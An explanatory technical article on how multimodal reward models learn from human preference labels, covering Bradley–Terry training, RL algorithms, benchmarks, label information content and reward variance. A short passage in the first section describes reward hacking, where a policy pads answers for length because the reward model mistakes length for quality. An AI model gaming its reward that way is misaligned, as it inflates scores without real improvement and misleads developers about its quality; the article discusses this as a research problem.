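# Scalar reward models trained on human preference labels, and richer reward signals for multimodal language models

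## How multimodal reward models learn from human comparisons

A multimodal language model takes text and images as input, and sometimes video or audio. After training it on large collections of data, developers usually refine it in a second phase, in which the model answers prompts, a judge rates the answers, and an algorithm makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Researchers call the judge a reward model if it is itself a model or a scoring layer on top of one. They call the model being trained the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

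A short program can judge answers to some prompts, such as geometry problems with known solutions. A request like "describe this photograph" has no answer key, so responses have to be judged by people's preferences instead. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues brought this use of preferences to multimodal models in 2023 with LLaVA-RLHF, which used a reward model to reduce invented details. *ASTERISM* (2026), a study of how multimodal models handle several images at once, describes recent systems that combine program-checked answers with reward models trained on preferences.

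For example, a policy might write two captions for a photograph of a dog asleep on a grey sofa: "A dog sleeps on a grey sofa" and "A dog sleeps on a grey sofa next to a cat". The photograph shows no cat, and an annotator who compares it with both captions picks the first. The record of that choice, called a preference label, contains the prompt, the two answers and which one the annotator chose, but usually not the reason.

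Much of what the literature calls human preference comes from models that imitate human judgments. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare many of its answers. For mathematics and instruction following, it used verifiers, which are programs that check an answer against a known solution. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 a correct reference answer and had it score candidate answers. There are also large sets of purely human labels, such as the 120,000 comparisons gathered by the MM-RLHF project.

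### From a label to a score

A scalar reward model is built from an ordinary multimodal language model, whose last layer turns its internal state into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Zang and colleagues replaced that layer with a score head, a small layer that averages the internal states over all tokens and turns the average into one number, $r(x, y)$. Here $x$ is the prompt with its image and $y$ is the answer. They froze the part of the network that encodes images and trained the language model and score head together.

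The standard training loss comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It treats the gap between two scores as a statement about how likely the annotator is to prefer one answer. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

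$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the accurate caption scores 1.2 and the caption with the cat scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the predicted preference is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If the scores were swapped, the predicted preference would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the predicted preference, so it is more than twice as large for the misordered pair (0.69) as for the well-ordered one (0.31). At a gap of 3, the loss is only 0.05 and the pair has little further effect on training.

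The loss depends only on the difference between the two captions' scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. As Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, training therefore determines the scores only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt, so a caption that scores 1.2 is not necessarily better than a bar chart answer that scores 0.9. Zang and colleagues ran into this in practice when average scores differed between general questions, text-heavy images and reasoning problems.

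Giving each answer a single score also forces the answers into a consistent order, but people's comparisons are not always consistent. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) merged about 94,000 crowdsourced judgements of answers about videos into a network of 57,998 links, each showing that one answer was preferred to another. Some links formed cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Removing these cycles meant discarding about 13,000 links.

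### What training does with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model without changing the policy is best-of-N sampling. The policy samples N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues tried this with four samples per question. Their own reward model raised the score of the open model InternVL2.5-8B from 51.2 to 61.4 on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills. The gain depends heavily on the policy. With the same reward model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose only from 57.8 to 58.7, and two older scalar reward models lowered its score to 56.8 and 54.9.

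Reinforcement learning changes the policy. A policy-gradient method samples an answer and then raises or lowers the probability of its tokens in proportion to the answer's advantage, which is its score minus the expected score. The two common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network, the critic, to predict it, and clips each update so that a single batch of answers cannot move the policy far. Zang and colleagues initialised their critic as a copy of the reward model and kept the policy close to its starting model.

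Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and lets the group supply the expectation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four captions of the sleeping dog score 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.37, and the advantages are about 1.36, −0.82, 0.54 and −1.09. Subtracting the mean cancels any shift shared by all answers to a prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores doesn't affect the advantages. GRPO is cruder within each answer because, as *ASTERISM* notes, it gives every token the same advantage. In the caption with the cat, "dog" and "sofa" get the same −0.82 as "cat".

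Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the policy's probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model.

Whichever algorithm uses it, the reward model's score only approximates quality. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises without a real improvement in quality. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists it among the risks of trained reward models. A familiar example involves length. If the preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer, the reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy drifts towards padding. Zang and colleagues therefore removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the other. Their trained policy scored higher on open-ended benchmarks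 without this filter, which they attribute to the benchmarks' use of language models as judges that overrate long answers.

### Scalar, critique-based and generative reward models

A scalar model gives its number and nothing else. Two other designs put words before the verdict or in place of the number.

| Kind | Input | Output | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Prompt with image, one answer | One number | One pass of the network per answer, no writing |
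| Critique-based | Prompt with image, one answer | A written assessment, then one number | Writing the assessment, plus a scoring pass |
| Generative | Prompt with image, usually two answers | A verdict in text, with or without reasoning before it | One token for a bare verdict, up to thousands with reasoning |

For the dog photograph, a critique-based model might first write that the second caption mentions a cat that is not in the image, and a score head would then read the caption together with that critique. Wu calls this design semi-scalar. A generative model would see both captions at once and write "A" or "B". *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic training loss for this case, which is the negative log-probability of the letter that matches the label. When the model reasons before answering, developers often train it by reinforcement learning instead, rewarding the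 reasoning and answer together with 1 if the final letter matches the label and 0 if it does not.

In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge that describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, checks those claims against its descriptions, weighs both answers by criteria suited to the task, and then scores each from 1 to 10. They allowed it up to 6,144 tokens per judgement. During training, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the correct labels were evenly split, so they added a reward for choosing the same answer when the order was swapped. Because this bias is common, careful evaluators run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the computation.

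Scalar models need comparatively little compute, though the advantage is smaller with images. Yang and colleagues observe that the image or video often makes up most of the input, and a conventional scalar model processes it again for every answer. Their variant places all the candidate answers after a single copy of the image and scores them in one pass. With four candidates, it ran up to 3.9 times faster. This speedup matters for GRPO, which needs a group of answers scored for every prompt.

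### The benchmarks and their current scores

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its preference accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks as the annotators did. Random guessing would get about 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a pair scored 1.2 and 0.4 counts the same as a pair scored 0.41 and 0.40.

*VL-RewardBench* (2024) contains 1,247 deliberately hard pairs covering general questions, hallucination and visual reasoning. *BaseReward* (2025) describes two ways to score the benchmark. Overall accuracy pools all pairs, while macro accuracy averages over the categories so that a large one does not dominate. The top published scores of 2026 are 83.5 overall, for the scalar model of Zhang and colleagues, and 82.2 macro, for the 4-billion-parameter scalar model of Yang and colleagues.

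A broader benchmark, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), has 5,211 expert-labelled pairs, 4,711 of them released, covering correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. The best models of early 2025 scored 72%. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 85.6% for a generative model that writes its own criteria before giving a verdict. Wang and colleagues list 91.1 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro as a prompted judge, but that figure is the plain mean of four category scores, so it is not directly comparable with the 85.6%. *Rationale Matters* measures its gain against a score of 82.2% for R1-Reward, an earlier generative model, but Zhang and colleagues got 53.0% when they re-ran that model. They report that the original test always placed the preferred answer first, and that in their own runs the model often got stuck repeating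 itself and gave no readable verdict.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 pairs, covering multiple-choice questions, long and short answers, safety and video. It reports ordinary accuracy and a stricter measure, Acc+, which credits a prompt only if the model orders all of its pairs correctly. Yang and colleagues reach 92.4% ordinary accuracy and *BaseReward* reaches 91.8%, a difference of one pair. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a scalar model on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, the project behind the benchmark, and it scored 94.7%. The same model scored 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, which is close to chance, so high agreement with one group of annotators does not guarantee agreement elsewhere.

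*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four, extends the test to models that produce images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, writing stories or guides that mix text and pictures, and reasoning with images. Each pair goes to the judge in both orders. For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues discarded pairs on which nearly all of nine existing judges agreed, so scores are lower than on the older tests. Human experts agree with each other more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro averages 76.3%, and the judge of Kumar and colleagues, which uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, has the best published result at 77.0%. Reward models trained on preferences mostly did worse than large general models with a good prompt. UnifiedReward, for example, scored 59.8% on text-to-image pairs, against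 64.1% for the open model Qwen3-VL-32B. Hu and colleagues suspect that these reward models were trained on labels for the output of older image generators.

All four benchmarks measure agreement with labels, which may not lead to a better policy. The evidence is mixed even for best-of-N, which involves no training. Hu and colleagues had seven prompted judges pick the best of eight answers and found correlations above 0.8 between the judges' benchmark scores and the quality of their picks. Li and colleagues found no such relation among their own scalar models.

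The main criticism of scalar reward models concerns their training loss. Bradley–Terry training only requires the model to score the preferred answer above the other, so the model can rely on any feature that separates the two. Suppose the rejected caption mentions a cat that isn't in the image and is also four words longer than the preferred caption. A reward model that detects absent animals and one that only penalizes length can both give it 0.4 and match the label. In either case, the policy receives only the 0.4, which doesn't identify the cat as the error. On this view, the score imitates the annotators' choices, including their mistakes, and a model trained on it learns little that was not already in the labels.

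## What a score trained on preference labels can contain

A scalar reward model can do more than imitate its labels, because it also has knowledge from pretraining, the earlier training on large general collections of data, and can apply it to answers that no annotator saw. The claim that it only imitates them rests on four premises, all largely correct: each label carries little information, the label omits the annotator's reason, Bradley–Terry training does not fix the zero point of the scores, and scoring new answers adds no evidence about what people prefer. These premises limit only what the model can learn about people.

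### How much information a label carries

A choice between two answers has two outcomes, so a label carries at most one bit. Annotators' mistakes reduce that. Suppose that one answer really is better, that either is equally likely to be the better one, and that annotators pick it with probability $p$. The label's information about which answer is better is then

$$I = 1 - h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

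At $p = 0.75$ this gives 0.19 bits. The 120,000 comparisons from the MM-RLHF project could carry at most 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. If the annotators were right three times out of four, the total would be about 22,600 bits, or 2.8 kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text.

It is realistic to assume that an annotator labels correctly three times out of four. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement rates of 63% to 73% between annotators on three well-known text datasets. If two annotators err independently and each is correct with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Those rates therefore correspond to a $p$ between 0.75 and 0.84, and to 0.20 to 0.36 bits per label. The conversion is rough because some disagreements reflect differences in taste, not mistakes.

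An even split between annotators is especially hard to read. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = d + a\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a careful annotator would find, $a$ is how much attention the annotator gives to it, and $d$ is a default habit, such as favouring a familiar format. With no default habit, a 50–50 split can mean that the answers are equally good ($\Delta = 0$) or that nobody noticed the difference ($a = 0$). A caption that gives a dog's green collar as blue might split annotators evenly for the second reason. Bradley–Terry training treats both cases as a gap of zero.

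Finding the better of two answers takes more labels when annotators are less attentive. By Xing's lower bound, doing so with at most a 10% chance of error takes at least 5 labels when $a\Delta = 0.8$, where 69% of annotators choose correctly. If attention falls to a quarter of that level, 55% choose correctly and the minimum rises to 65 labels.

Xing also measured the information in real choices, using data from an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time people took to choose carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. These were perceptual judgements with a known right answer, so the figures may not carry over to captions.

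Having only a page's worth of information in the labels is less of a problem because pretraining has already taught the model to interpret images. Li and colleagues froze a 2-billion-parameter multimodal model and trained only a linear layer of 2,048 weights on one of its intermediate layers, using web captions and altered copies of them. The same method on a 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. Training used no human preference labels, and labelled data served only to choose the layer. Labels, or substitutes for them, can therefore be used just to select which of the features a network already computes should count as quality. This is also why reward models generalise. The best scalar models do far better than chance on new pairs, which a record of past choices alone could not do.

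### What a label leaves out

Picking out the right features is hard because many of them fit the same labels. Suppose annotators compared two pairs of captions, for photographs that contain no cat and no bus:

| Photograph | Preferred caption | Rejected caption |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | "A brown dog is asleep on a grey sofa" | "Dog and cat, sofa" |
| Market | "Two people walk past a fruit stall in the rain" | "People, fruit stall, bus" |

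Both preferred captions name fewer false objects, contain more words and have better style. A reward model that scores captions on any one of these properties matches both labels. The three properties can rank other captions differently, as with the pair from the previous section, "A dog sleeps on a grey sofa" and the same caption with "next to a cat" added. Counting false objects favours the first caption, counting words favours the second, and judging style does not clearly favour either.

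Li and colleagues trained a scalar model to prefer human captions to the policy's own captions of the same images. The two kinds differed in author, length and style as well as in accuracy. The model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and in every best-of-N test it picked the caption with more invented content. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) likewise traces unstable judgements in reward models to over-reliance on unstable features.

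Better-chosen comparisons help. A dataset in which the longer answer often loses rules out the length rule, and changing one fact in a caption keeps the author and style the same. But Xing proves that if attention and default habits can vary freely from pair to pair, any ranking of the answers is compatible with any set of choice frequencies, given suitable habits. Resolving this ambiguity requires an outside assumption, such as that the habit depends only on length, or another kind of measurement, rather than more labels of the same kind.

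Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because the flaw in C is obvious only next to B. The log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0. With one score per answer, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, 2.4, which implies that 92% prefer A to C. Only 60% do, so a Bradley–Terry model cannot match all three percentages. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B above A.

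Real votes show a small amount of the same kind of inconsistency. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The difference is large enough to reject the single-score model statistically, but the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Part of the inconsistency may come from pooling different voters and prompts.

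### A zero point that differs by prompt

The third premise is true, but it is the least damaging. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, treats two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt: $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. The paper shows that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy.

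The second result follows from the usual training objective, which is the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Adding $f(x)$ to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. If the starting policy wrote only the two dog captions, each would start with a probability of 50%. With $\beta = 1$, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 would change those probabilities to 69% and 31%, and so would scores of 6.2 and 5.4.

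The shift does cause problems when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping every training answer that scores above 1.0. Li and colleagues add that a score also has no stable meaning across versions of a reward model.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. On these grounds, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model need only preserve the correct ranking, which an ordinary binary classifier can learn to do. Gap size does matter in reinforcement learning, where halving every gap has the same effect on the best policy as doubling $\beta$, so the policy stays closer to where it started. In Xing's model, evenly inattentive annotators produce this kind of shrinkage. The spread of scores also affects how fast the policy learns.

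### Scoring answers that nobody labelled

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores thousands of new answers. It is tempting to count these scores as extra feedback, but the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, rules that out. Let $H$ stand for people's preferences, $D$ for the labels, $K$ for the pretrained network and $S$ for all the scores the reward model will ever give. Preferences can influence the scores only through the labels and the pretraining, so

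$$I(H; S) \le I(H; D, K).$$

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the labels, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and the optimisation is exact.

The experiments were on summarising online posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same language model and learned from the same preference pairs. The team trained one policy on the labelled pairs with DPO. For a second policy, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the starting model, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO with the top and bottom summaries as a new pair. This used no extra human labels, yet the second policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was roughly 10 to 12 points higher than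 the first's across different amounts of preference data. Applying the same procedure to the first policy improved it too.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Doubling the passes over the original pairs did not close it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for sampling barely helped, which counts against the idea that the number of samples matters. The procedure still improved the policy trained on the labelled pairs when all those pairs came from a single model, so the gain did not depend on the reward model having been trained on more varied data.

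They settled on the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Learning a good judge can then take fewer labels than learning a good writer, and reinforcement learning searches only for policies that the simple judge rates highly. If this explanation is right, the gain should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, where there is little to write, the gain fell to about one point. It disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, because judging would require the reference text, and a model with that text could copy it.

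This evidence comes from a single text task, but the reasoning also fits images well. Checking whether a photograph contains a cat seems easier than writing a full and accurate description of it. The theorem still holds because it assumes unlimited computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play using only the rules of each game and no human games. By standard measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since the rules already determine the best moves. But a learner with limited computation gains knowledge it can use by working out the consequences of what it already has.

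### New evidence and better use of old evidence

The fourth premise also applies to models that write critiques, although people often use it to argue that these models should replace scalar ones. A critique, like a score, is a product of the model's labels and pretraining, so the same inequality limits what it can reveal about people.

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises scalar models for ignoring the written explanations that good annotators provide. However, its own model was trained without any new explanations from annotators. It learned first from reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for 200,000 existing preference pairs, and then from rewards for matching the labels. GPT-4o's knowledge did enter the training data, which may be valuable, but a scalar model could also learn from GPT-4o's judgements.

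A fair comparison between reward models therefore has to separate signals that add evidence from methods that use existing evidence better:

| Signal or method | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Explanations written by annotators | Their reasons for a choice |
| Ratings and rankings | More detail per judgement |
| Verifiers | Facts about the image or the answer |
| New labels on the policy's answers | Preferences about its current mistakes |
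| Reasoning before a verdict | Better use of labels and pretraining |
| Splitting an answer into claims or criteria | Better use of labels and pretraining |

The most direct remedy is to ask people for more than a two-way choice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10. Each rating could carry up to 3.3 bits. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues estimated the benefit of richer answers for a classifier that learns whether words are positive or negative. To reach 75% accuracy, the classifier needed simulated annotators to answer 1,310 questions when they labelled one word at a time, 468 when they picked and labelled the most extreme of four words, and 191 when they ranked all four and marked where the positive ones ended.

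Richer questions take longer to answer, though. In a crowdsourced study by the same team, people took about 4.4 seconds to give a single label, 6.5 to pick and 17.3 to rank. Multiplied by the number of questions each method needs, that comes to about 95 minutes for single labels, 51 for picking and 55 for ranking. Picking therefore takes the least time, even though ranking needs the fewest questions. These times may be quite different when people compare long image descriptions.

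Verifiers add factual evidence about the image, such as whether it contains a cat, but they don't measure how much people mind errors. Li and colleagues used lightweight verifiers to label the policy's own candidate captions, then retrained their linear layer on those labels. Using the retrained layer to choose among captions cut hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR, a measure of how often captions mention absent objects. The experiment combines two of the advantages in the table, because the labels were new and concerned mistakes that this policy actually makes.

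Xing notes that annotation platforms typically already record how long each decision takes. People in the bar experiment took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so decision times could help distinguish a real tie from a difference that annotators missed.

Other methods only reconstruct what a label omitted. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses a language model such as GPT-4o to guess which features led to each choice, covering style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Good guesses could steer a reward model away from the length rule. But if annotators chose an answer for its length, a plausible but wrong guess would hide that.

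### What one number averages away

Annotators often want different things, though the argument so far has mostly assumed that one answer is better and that they try to find it. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer a short caption to a detailed one, valuing them at 1.0 and 0.9. The other 40% are blind and rely on the detail, so they value the short caption at 0.1 and the detailed one at 1.0. The detailed caption has the higher average value, 0.94 against 0.64. But 60% of labels favour the short one, so Bradley–Terry training scores it 0.41 higher.

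The loss arises because a label records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so pooled labels amount to a vote. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues that Bradley–Terry training on such data behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

One response is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of this approach, in which the gap between two answers' scores follows a logistic distribution centred on the difference between two fixed scores. Earlier distributional reward models also used a preset shape, such as a bell curve. A bell curve has one peak, so it cannot represent a group in which some people like an answer and others dislike it.

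*Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September 2026, does not assume a fixed shape for the distribution. The paper often calls preferences "multimodal", meaning that the distribution has several peaks, but its models handle only text. The method takes an existing 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model, removes its score head, freezes the rest, and adds a diffusion network of about 12 million parameters. Diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, trains a network to remove noise from data, so that it can then turn pure noise into new samples.

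Here the data are scores. In training, the method mixes a known score $r_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the noise level $t$ rises, and the network learns to predict the noise from $r_t$, $t$ and the frozen model's representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, it starts from noise and cleans it up in 10 steps. Doing this 32 times from different noise gives 32 scores, whose spread estimates the range of human opinion. The whole procedure takes 1.63 times as long as the original scalar model.

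The main version learned from 569,000 examples, each rated on some of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. A second version learned from 273,000 preference pairs. These pairs have no ratings, so the team gave every preferred answer the same target score and every rejected answer the same lower score. The team also added a Bradley–Terry loss. A single label cannot show how opinions on a pair vary, so this version has to infer any variation from similar examples.

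People disagree in the way the method assumes. In a dataset with several helpfulness ratings per answer, on a scale from 0 to 4, 43% of answers had ratings at least two points apart, and 24% had both low and high ratings. Wang and colleagues compared the main version's predictions with these ratings using Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become the other. The distance was 0.80 for helpfulness, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the baseline did better on two of three distance measures. The model's scores formed separate groups for 63% of the answers on which raters disagreed sharply, but also for 38% of those on which raters differed by at most one point.

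In the headline comparison, the main version averages 66.2 over six scores on ordinary text benchmarks, against 62.3 for a scalar model trained on the same ratings. The gain is smaller over the scalar model that supplied the frozen network, which averages 64.3 with its original head. Skywork-Reward-V2, a different scalar model of the same size, averages 76.9, and the authors acknowledge that their model used far less data than the strongest scalar models.

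The spread is most useful for deciding when the model should abstain. On pairs that test helpfulness, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the model skipped the 30% of pairs with the highest uncertainty. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the average score improved best-of-N accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO against each reward model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the policy's score rose from 59.4 to 74.8 with the diffusion model and to 73.6 with the original scalar model. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, the two trained policies scored 2.0 and 1.3, both very low. PPO needs a single number, so the team averaged the diffusion model's 32 samples and then the 19 attributes, which meant that training did not use the distribution that the model was built to capture.

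## Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Preference accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, but policy-gradient training also depends on the size of the gap. A reward model can therefore rank every answer correctly and still improve a policy very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this under simplified conditions and tests it on text models. The analysis centers on reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for answers the current policy is likely to give.

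### Order and separation

Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true reward, meaning the quality that developers actually want to raise, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score. Both lie between −1 and 1. For a prompt $x$ and some way $D$ of drawing pairs of answers, accuracy is

$$\operatorname{acc}_x(r) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

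Reward variance for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's expected score on the prompt. The right-hand form is half the average squared gap between two sampled answers. Dividing every score by 100 leaves accuracy unchanged but cuts variance by a factor of 10,000. Variance, for its part, makes no reference to the true reward, so a reward model with bad judgement can have plenty of it.

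Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four captions for the photograph of a dog asleep on a grey sofa, and two reward models score them:

| Caption | True reward | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A cat sits at a table" | −0.75 | 0.50 | −0.8 |
| "A dog sleeps on a sofa next to a cat" | −0.25 | 0.51 | −0.9 |
| "A dog is on a sofa" | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| "A dog sleeps on a grey sofa" | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.9 |

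The narrow model orders all six pairs correctly and has a variance of 0.000125. The wide model swaps the two worst captions, so it orders five of the six pairs correctly, and its variance is 0.55.

### Why low variance slows training

Razin and colleagues study training in the limit of very small steps, with exact gradients, which lets them treat progress as a function of continuous time. Let $\bar V$ be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Their first theorem concerns the time $t_\gamma$ that it takes for the expected reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount $\gamma$:

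$$t_\gamma \ge C\,\bar V^{-1/3}.$$

The bound holds for progress in either the reward model's score or the true reward. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the maximum answer length $L$, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters.

If the four captions were the only training example, the variance factor would be 20 for the narrow model and 1.2 for the wide one, a 16-fold difference. The theorem gives only minimum times, so the actual times could differ by more or less than 16-fold. $C$ also contains a factor of $1/(8L^2)$, which is about one two-millionth for the 512-token limit in the experiments. The theorem is therefore useless for predicting how long a run will take, though it does show how time scales with variance.

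The proof starts from the gradient, which sums the effects of all answers, each weighted by its probability and by how far its score is from the average. For any threshold $c$, answers that score within $c$ of the average contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining answers have a total probability of at most $\operatorname{Var}/c^2$, which limits their contribution too. The sum of the two limits is smallest when $c$ is proportional to $\operatorname{Var}^{1/3}$, which produces the cube root.

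The rest of the proof shows that the variance can grow only slowly while it is small, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. The parameters therefore stay near their starting values for a long time, and so does every expected reward, including the true one.

The result is tighter for a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. The exponent becomes −1/2, and the two caption models differ 66-fold. For such a policy it is also easy to calculate how fast the true reward rises at the very start. With $n$ equally likely answers, the chain rule gives

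$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r^*]\Big|_{t=0} = \frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(r, r^*) = \frac{1}{n}\,\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_{r^*},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the true reward, and the $\sigma$'s are their standard deviations. The rate is 0.0016 for the narrow model and 0.097 for the wide one, which is 62 times faster. The wide model's misordered pair lowers $\rho$ from 1.00 to 0.93, a trivial loss next to a spread that is 66 times as large.

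### Fast and slow reward models at any accuracy

A further theorem shows that, for any tabular starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which a given gain in true reward takes arbitrarily long, and an almost entirely inaccurate one under which the same gain comes quickly. The accurate model's scores all lie within a band of width $1/T$, and the time needed grows in proportion to $T$. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a score of 1 and all others a score close to 0, and it ranks most of those others in the wrong order. If there are 10,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.02%. Training with it takes time at most proportional to one over the good answer's starting probability, so the gain is guaranteed to be quick only if the policy already produces that answer now and then.

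These are existence proofs about hand-built reward models, so they don't show how often real ones behave this way. They also don't imply that higher accuracy slows training, since in the general version of the theorem, fast and slow reward models exist at almost every level of accuracy.

Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 66 would fix the example above, but a reward model can also use its full range and still give nearly equal scores to the captions that the policy typically writes. For example, it might give 1.0 to a caption that names the dog's breed and the sofa's fabric, and between 0.50 and 0.53 to all the captions the policy typically writes. Its ranking could be perfect, yet the policy would almost never sample the caption that scores 1.0.

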